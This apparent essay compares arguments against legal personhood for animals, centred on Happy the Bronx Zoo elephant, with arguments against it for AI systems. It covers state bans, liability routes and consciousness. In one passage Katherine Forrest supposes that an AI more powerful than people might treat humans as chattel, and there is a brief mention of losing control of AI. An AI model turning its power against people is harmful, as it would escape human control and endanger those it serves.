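DiFiore thought that arguments for better treatment of animals "should be directed to the legislature". This is a common answer, which judges in Connecticut and Oregon have also given. Legislators can hear from farmers, scientists and zoos, write rules for different species, and delay a change until those affected have prepared for it, whereas a judge hears from two parties about one animal.

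The difficulty in New York, as DiFiore conceded, is that courts "ultimately define the scope" of habeas corpus and legislation cannot curtail it. She instead cited New York's animal statutes, many of which distinguish animals from persons, as evidence of a long-standing view that animals have no right to liberty. Rivera replied that legislators may add protections for animals but cannot take away a right that comes from being autonomous. Her reply assumes the right exists, which was the question before the court, but she was correct that the judges had to answer that question themselves.

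Wilson replied that New York's judges have often changed the common law without waiting for the legislature. In 1916 they let an injured driver sue a car manufacturer with which he had no contract, although earlier law generally required one. Judges granted habeas petitions to free enslaved people and to remove wives and children from abusive homes, when they could have left reform to the legislature.

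Liebman examined the hearings behind Idaho's and Utah's nonpersonhood statutes and found invented examples and misdescriptions of what animal advocates want. He accepts that deferring to legislators is a credible position in the abstract, but argues that judges should not assume legislators will deliberate carefully. His evidence comes from two legislatures, both considering bills to prohibit personhood. It shows that a judge who defers may be leaving the question to people who will not study it, but not that judges would settle it better. The courts' reasoning in some of the NhRP's cases gives little reason to be confident that they would.

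### Cupp's alternative: stronger duties on humans

Cupp calls his position centrist. He rejects both the view that the law needs no change and animal personhood, which he considers radical and unworkable. Animals would remain property, but as more than mere things, because cruelty laws protect them but not objects such as chairs. Where the law fails to prevent mistreatment, he wants legislators to impose stricter duties on owners, and he wants officials to enforce those duties better. He expects this to happen because most Americans now know animals as companions rather than livestock, and because scientists keep learning more about animals' minds.

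Cupp's best example is the punishment of cruelty. In 1990 only six states treated serious animal cruelty as a felony, and by 2014 every state did. Legislators made that change without recognising any animal as a person. Few voters or businesses defend the torture of a dog, however, so farming is a harder test. *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes exemptions for farming. A 2019 federal law against crushing, burning or drowning animals, for instance, does not apply to "customary and normal" agricultural practices. Liebman objects that property status itself helps to justify industrial farming. Cupp has written that ending that status for every animal that can feel pain would have "monumental" consequences for food and research, which suggests that he sees the same connection but considers it a reason to keep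 property status.

The approach depends on the distinction between soft and strong rights. Wilson cites the bald eagle as one example of an animal with a right, since federal law forbids people to capture or kill one without a permit. Cupp would call this a soft right, because only the government can prosecute the offender. A strong right would let a lawyer sue in the eagle's name. Cupp is willing to see soft rights expand but opposes strong rights for any animal.

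### What each approach offered Happy

| | Welfare law | Habeas corpus, as the NhRP sought it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Prosecutors and regulators | The NhRP, on Happy's behalf |
| On what ground | The zoo broke a cruelty law or a standard of care | The confinement is unjust to an autonomous being |
| For what remedy | A penalty for the offender | Transfer to a sanctuary |
| Why it did not help | The NhRP did not claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law | The court held that the writ protects only humans |

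Supporters of personhood often say that welfare law leaves a gap in enforcement. Police and prosecutors have human victims to attend to, and they may not want to bring a case in districts that depend on large farms. Christopher Berry, the NhRP's executive director, told Reason that criminal cases aim at jail or fines, while his group wants a judge to order the wrong to stop.

Happy's case does not fit this description. The zoo was accredited and subject to the federal Animal Welfare Act, and the NhRP did not dispute that it met every rule on elephant care, so even a diligent prosecutor would have had no violation to prosecute. The problem was the standards themselves, which allowed a zoo to keep a social animal alone for years. Under Cupp's approach, legislators could prohibit the practice. New York's legislators banned the use of elephants in entertainment acts in 2017, but they exempted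 accredited zoos.

Habeas corpus would have put Happy's own situation before a judge, who would have had to decide what was good for her. The zoo's chief veterinarian said that a move would cause her "substantial stress" and endanger her health. Even the proposed sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants in captivity may be hostile to each other. Several veterinary associations warned that outsiders could override owners' choices about treatment. Wilson replied that in every custody dispute, courts decide where a child would be better off. The method is fairly compared, but a judge knows far more about what children need than about what elephants need.

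Happy died on 26 May 2026, according to Born Free USA's campaign page *Tell the Bronx Zoo*, which asks the public to write to the zoo about moving Patty. WNYC's *What's Next for the Last Elephant in New York City?* reports that Patty is now the only elephant there. The legislative route that DiFiore recommended also failed to get Happy out of the zoo in the four years between the ruling and her death.

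### The horse named Justice

The case of Justice, an Oregon horse, shows a real gap in enforcement. His owner's neglect left him with chronic injuries that required expensive veterinary care for the rest of his life. In 2018 the Animal Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued the owner in the horse's name to recover the cost. Oregon's supreme court had already held that an animal can be a "victim" under the state's cruelty law, and the group argued that a victim should be able to claim damages.

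The group wanted to turn a soft right into a strong one. It did not ask for a new standard of treatment, because the law already forbade neglect. One of its lawyers, Ariel Flint, told Reason that personhood of this kind "can just mean allowing animals to enforce the few rights that they have". This change would be unlikely to disrupt farming or research because it would not ban anything that was legal before, though owners who break the law would face more claims.

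An Oregon appeals court ruled against the horse in 2022, and the state's supreme court declined to review the decision. According to Liebman, the appeals judges did not rule out Oregon law one day recognising an animal as a person, but said the courts were not the place to achieve it.

Legislators could close this gap without making the horse a person by letting whoever now cares for a neglected animal recover the cost of its future care from the person who harmed it. The plaintiff would then be human, as in the North Carolina cases that Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, a free-market conservation group, offers as a model. In those cases, neighbours sued pig farms over noxious conditions, and a federal judge noted that the same conditions made the pigs suffer. Wood's approach works when an animal's interests coincide with those of someone who can sue, so it would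 not have helped Happy, whose confinement injured no neighbour.

### Nussbaum's objection from the animals' side

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum filed a brief urging the court to release Happy, but she has criticised the NhRP's reasoning for years. In a 2017 article that Cupp quotes, she accuses Wise of playing "bait and switch". She says he wins sympathy for a few species by stressing their likeness to humans, and has some "as yet unannounced rationale" for the rest. Cupp suspects the same, but he fears the wider rationale, whereas Nussbaum wants advocates to start with it.

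Nussbaum's alternative is the capabilities approach, which is based on what a particular creature needs to live a full life of its own kind. The NhRP stressed that Happy was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror. Nussbaum considers that resemblance to humans irrelevant and cares instead that elephants walk long distances and live in close social groups, and that Happy could do neither. Wilson quoted Nussbaum when he described the harm, though much of his opinion also relied on Happy's intelligence.

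This approach largely avoids the dilution argument. It does not rank individuals by cognitive ability, so nobody has to compare a disabled child with a chimpanzee, and each has a claim to what its own life requires. Legislators could also use it to write welfare standards, such as requiring zoos to give social animals company. As a basis for lawsuits, however, it would cover many more animals than Wise's test. Cupp points out that every animal with some minimal capacities would presumably be entitled to have its case heard in court, and a caged hen might have a stronger case than Happy did.

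## How the objections carry over to machines

Legislators have done more than judges to connect animal personhood with AI personhood. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 each passed a statute that bars both in a single sentence. No court has recognised an AI system as a legal person, and Liebman finds only one government that has appeared to do so. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but it never released a document confirming this, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt for a technology conference.

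### Statutes that exclude animals and AI together

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted ...", but it preserves the status of any corporation, municipality or other legal entity that Idaho recognised before July 2022. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities, including courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, among them AI, nonhuman animals, land, plants and weather. It defines legal personhood as both legal rights and obligations. Read literally, the statute stops a Utah judge from holding an AI system liable as well as from giving it rights.

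Idaho's sentence about corporations corrected an earlier draft. Representative Tammy Nichols, the sponsor, first proposed to deny personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", words that cover humans and arguably companies. Six days after the first hearing, she presented a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected business entities. A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood to corporations too, but legislators replaced the ban with an ordinary definition of "person" before passing the bill. Some accounts, such as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, still count North Dakota as a third state with a ban.

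Nichols told her colleagues that nonhuman personhood would make human rights "coequal" with those of animals and AI, and that the farming industry had brought the issue to her. As an example involving machines, she said a Texas brothel planned to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman traced the story to a Canadian company that wanted to open a robot brothel in Houston in 2018. The city council prohibited it, and he found no sign that anyone had mentioned rights for the robots. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group, gave a more serious reason for the bill, arguing that property rights include the right to own and control animals and technology. In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks talked about a Brazilian river, Happy the elephant and dairy cows. AI seems to have been a minor concern in both states.

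Liebman mainly criticizes the statutes for excluding some nonhumans and not others. Brooks said his bill identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", yet Utah law elsewhere counts corporations as persons. When an Idaho senator raised the same inconsistency, Nichols answered only that her bill would not affect corporations. Liebman also points out that the statutes refuse to call animals persons, although animals in both states already have some of a person's rights, such as protection from cruelty. This second criticism has little force for AI, which has no such protections. The inconsistency over corporations matters as much for AI as for elephants, although a legislator could reply with the proxy account, on which a corporation is only a vehicle for the humans behind it.

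The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, partly because the law takes from judges a question that the common law leaves to them. A trial court dismissed the case that May as nonjusticiable, meaning the court could not properly decide the dispute, so the constitutional question remains open.

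Several newer bills deal with AI alone. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Missouri's *HB 2286* copies Utah's list almost word for word, but Oklahoma's bill is about machines. The Oklahoma House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it had apparently stalled by June, when High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. Tennessee's two chambers passed a similar bill in April, 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The sponsor of Kentucky's bill, Democrat Adrielle Camuel, also wants to stop anyone using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James,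 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). In Idaho and Utah, by contrast, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bans and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. Denying personhood to AI appears to have broader support than denying it to animals.

### Critics who have made the comparison

Cupp's CV, current to September 2026, lists the legal personhood of animals and AI as a research interest. It also lists a June 2023 talk in Aix, France, called "Robot Remedies and the Faces of Legal Personhood", but no publications on AI. Applying his arguments to machines therefore means extending them, and he might not accept the results.

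John Ehrett, a lawyer and former chief counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, compares AI directly with chimpanzees in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies. He observes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to have many of the traits that the NhRP claimed for chimpanzees. They describe themselves, communicate with one another, follow something like a morality and solve hard problems. The *Lavery* judges held that such traits did not make Tommy a person, and Ehrett thinks judges should say the same about AI. He endorses as "exactly right" Cupp's statement that humans are persons because they belong to a community in which moral agency is the norm.

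Ehrett would prefer judges to treat AI as a tool, because he believes that models predict words without comprehending them. For judges who see AI as more independent than a tool, he draws on the chimpanzee cases. But corporations are legal persons and comprehend nothing, so a lack of comprehension cannot by itself rule out legal personhood. The case against personhood for AI therefore depends more on the objections from the animal cases than Ehrett suggests.

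### Whether a machine could answer for its conduct

Cupp limits his claim about who can bear duties to beings "of which we are presently aware". That qualification could matter a great deal for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, though not for elephants, since nobody expects them to become able to follow laws. An AI agent can read a regulation, work out whether a planned action would break it and change the plan. But a court could not hold the agent accountable for a breach, because it owns nothing the court could take and cannot be imprisoned.

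Ehrett asks how a machine could be punished. Withdrawing a model from use might be a kind of death penalty, and a court could order its developer to retrain it, but he doubts that this would hold the machine accountable and asks whether a robot can feel pain or frustration. A corporation cannot feel them either, yet courts enforce its duties by taking its money. In 2017 the European Parliament raised a similar possibility for advanced robots, which would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Technologists objected, and the Parliament's later resolutions have not revived the idea. Still, an agent with its own funds or insurance could pay damages, and some scholars whom Liebman cites would hold AI directly liable, even for crimes. Liebman adds that an entity that has to pay judgments would probably need a right to own property. This approach starts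 with duties and adds the rights needed to meet them, whereas the NhRP asks for a right and treats duties as irrelevant.

Ehrett's better objection is about identity. A chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many machines in data centres. If a conversation causes harm, it is unclear whether the interface or the model would be responsible. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) likewise argues that the "swarm-like nature" of advanced systems makes them worse candidates for personhood. This problem does not arise with elephants. Legislators could define the boundaries of an AI agent, as they do for companies, which exist as separate entities only because someone registered them. The duty-bearing objection therefore holds for AI agents under current law, but it might not hold if the law changed.

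The human-community account excludes machines because they are not human, however reliably they obey the law. With animals, Cupp never has to choose between this ground and the capacity for duties, because both exclude every elephant. He would have to choose if a machine could be held accountable. Such a machine would have a claim to personhood if accountability is what matters, but if Cupp excludes it for not being human, his long argument about duties explains very little and the charge of speciesism becomes harder to answer. His remark that living Neanderthals might qualify does not settle which ground matters, since Neanderthals were human too.

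His test, which judges a being by the norm for its kind, is also hard to apply to manufactured things. If the kind is all software, almost none of its members can bear responsibility, but if it is one particular model, every copy would meet the norm as soon as one did.

Ehrett can avoid this problem with a claim that Cupp does not use in his published argument. He holds that rights come from the created nature of human beings, and he reads the *Lavery* decisions as natural-law arguments that don't use the term. This would permanently exclude machines. It would also require judges to adopt a religious or metaphysical premise that the New York courts never stated, and many would refuse.

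### AI as a vehicle for human interests

Under the proxy account, AI could gain legal personhood without anyone deciding what AI is. Ehrett thinks the easiest route is for a company to claim its system's output as its own protected speech. The chatbot company Character.AI tried a version of this after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, so other companies can still make the argument.

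Another route is to register an ordinary company and let an AI system run it. The legal scholar Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho's ban conflicts with the status of such companies, and that Idaho should repeal it. An Ohio bill would close this route. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), it would prohibit AI systems from holding leadership positions in a business, owning property or bearing liability.

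According to Liebman, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that powerful human interests could exploit the personhood of machines. A person who profits from an AI system could leave the system to take the blame, much as shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts.

In a recent paper, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why this would be worse with AI than with ordinary firms (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose a business with a million dollars in assets causes a million dollars of harm. If it is one entity, the victim can recover the whole sum, but if the owner has split it evenly into a hundred entities and only one caused the harm, the victim can recover only ten thousand dollars.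 Minimum capital requirements for each entity do little to prevent this, because the owner can keep creating small ones. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together, and insurers cannot spread the risk. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentive matters most, but that under current rules the developer pays for only a small fraction of the harm.

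This objection is more practical than Cupp's, and probably a better one for the next few years. It holds whether or not AI is intelligent, conscious or law-abiding. It has little bearing on elephants, because their owners go to court to keep them.

### Four grounds compared

The table applies four possible grounds for personhood to four entities. The entries for the AI agent are inferences from the arguments above, because no court has ruled on an AI agent's personhood.

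| Ground | Infant | Elephant | Corporation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can bear legal duties | No | No | Yes, through its officers and assets | Not now; possibly, if the law gave it assets and a fixed identity |
| Belongs to the human community | Yes | No | No, though its members do | No |
| Is sentient | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Serves as a proxy for humans | No | No | Yes | Possibly, as a registered entity |

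American law treats infants and corporations as persons, and elephants and machines as property. No single criterion produces that result, so critics of animal personhood have to combine two. They can define a person as either a human or a being that can bear duties, or they can define a person as either a human or a proxy for humans. Both definitions fit present law and exclude elephants, but either could also include a machine. Elephants qualify only on sentience, the criterion on which a machine's case is most uncertain.

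### Consciousness, embryos and the predicted harms

Hoel and Aguirre build their case against AI personhood on that uncertainty. They argue that human-like rights require the kind of consciousness that can ground personhood. They think today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even a conscious one would not have the right kind of consciousness. They also oppose corporate-style personhood for AI and discuss the danger of losing control of AI. Their main test is almost the reverse of Cupp's. It excludes an obedient machine that feels nothing, while an elephant meets at least the first requirement, consciousness. Read strictly, the test would also exclude a human born permanently unconscious, so they too need a separate reason to include every human.

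Others think personhood may suit some future systems, as Alexander, Simon and a co-author argued in November 2025. In 2024 Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, imagined an AI that persuades a judge it has thoughts of its own and objects to its treatment. She asked whether the law would then treat it as effectively chattel. She added that if AI becomes more powerful than people, it might apply the same reasoning to them. Ehrett replies that this fear is a reason to stop building powerful AI, which humans still control, and not a reason to give it rights. He is right that the threat has no bearing on what a machine deserves, but his reply does not address Forrest's first question, about a machine that really can suffer.

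In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) finds it inconsistent to grant personhood to embryos but refuse it to AI. Under Utah policy, for example, "unborn persons" have the same right to life as people already born. The comparison is awkward for anyone who bases personhood on present abilities, since an embryo has none. A defender of the human-community account can answer that an embryo is human and a machine is not. That answer works only if an embryo already belongs to the community, and Americans fiercely disagree about whether it does.

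Ehrett also repeats the dilution argument, that a cognitive test for personhood would weaken the protection of disabled people. He writes that if personhood depends on intelligence, and intelligence is a spectrum, "then personhood is a spectrum, too", and he expects more pressure for abortion and euthanasia. The worry is more serious for machines than for chimpanzees, because a cognitive test would put a chimpanzee above only the most severely impaired humans but could put a machine above nearly everyone. The prediction still depends on courts choosing intelligence as the test, and proposals based on liability or the capacity to suffer do not rank anyone by ability.

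The fear of disruption is also greater with machines. DiFiore worried about how many petitions would follow a ruling for Happy, but elephants are few and breed slowly. Liebman notes that a programmer might one day create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. If each could vote, speak freely or demand electricity, whoever controlled them could swing elections and drain resources. But refusing rights to beings that suffer on that scale would be an atrocity. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger therefore wants a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI, so that nobody has to face this choice. A moratorium can't avoid the choice for elephants because they already exist.

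### Developer liability compared with animal welfare law

Critics of AI personhood usually propose an alternative that, like Cupp's welfare approach, would keep the nonhuman as property and place the legal duties on people. Ehrett wants courts to apply ordinary products liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes. He also wants Congress to make clear that Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, does not cover generative AI. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm, or the developer where the fault lies in the design. It would also require developers to prioritise safety and require those responsible to report serious incidents.

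Unlike an anticruelty law, which restrains the owner for the sake of a being that can be harmed, Ohio's bill protects people from the machine but doesn't protect the machine. Rise for Animals, an advocacy group, makes a related complaint on behalf of animals, objecting that Utah's law lists living, breathing animals alongside AI and inanimate objects. The lack of protection for machines doesn't matter if AI cannot suffer. But if some future system can, products liability would not protect it, because a developer could mistreat it without injuring any human.

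Cupp's distinction between soft and strong rights suggests a middle position, though he has not proposed it for machines. Legislators could forbid people to cause suffering in AI systems and leave enforcement to officials, without making any system a legal person. The Idaho and Utah bans appear to allow this, since both states punish cruelty to animals while denying them legal personhood.

Ohio's bill goes beyond legal status and declares AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes under state law. The Regulatory Review objects that such declarations are premature when Anthropic, an AI developer, calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". A later legislature could repeal the declaration, but until then courts would have to treat a disputed scientific question as settled. Ehrett supports the bill's aims but has a different complaint about the wording. Oklahoma's sponsor said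 that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, but Ehrett points out that nobody has seen a need for a law denying personhood to hammers.
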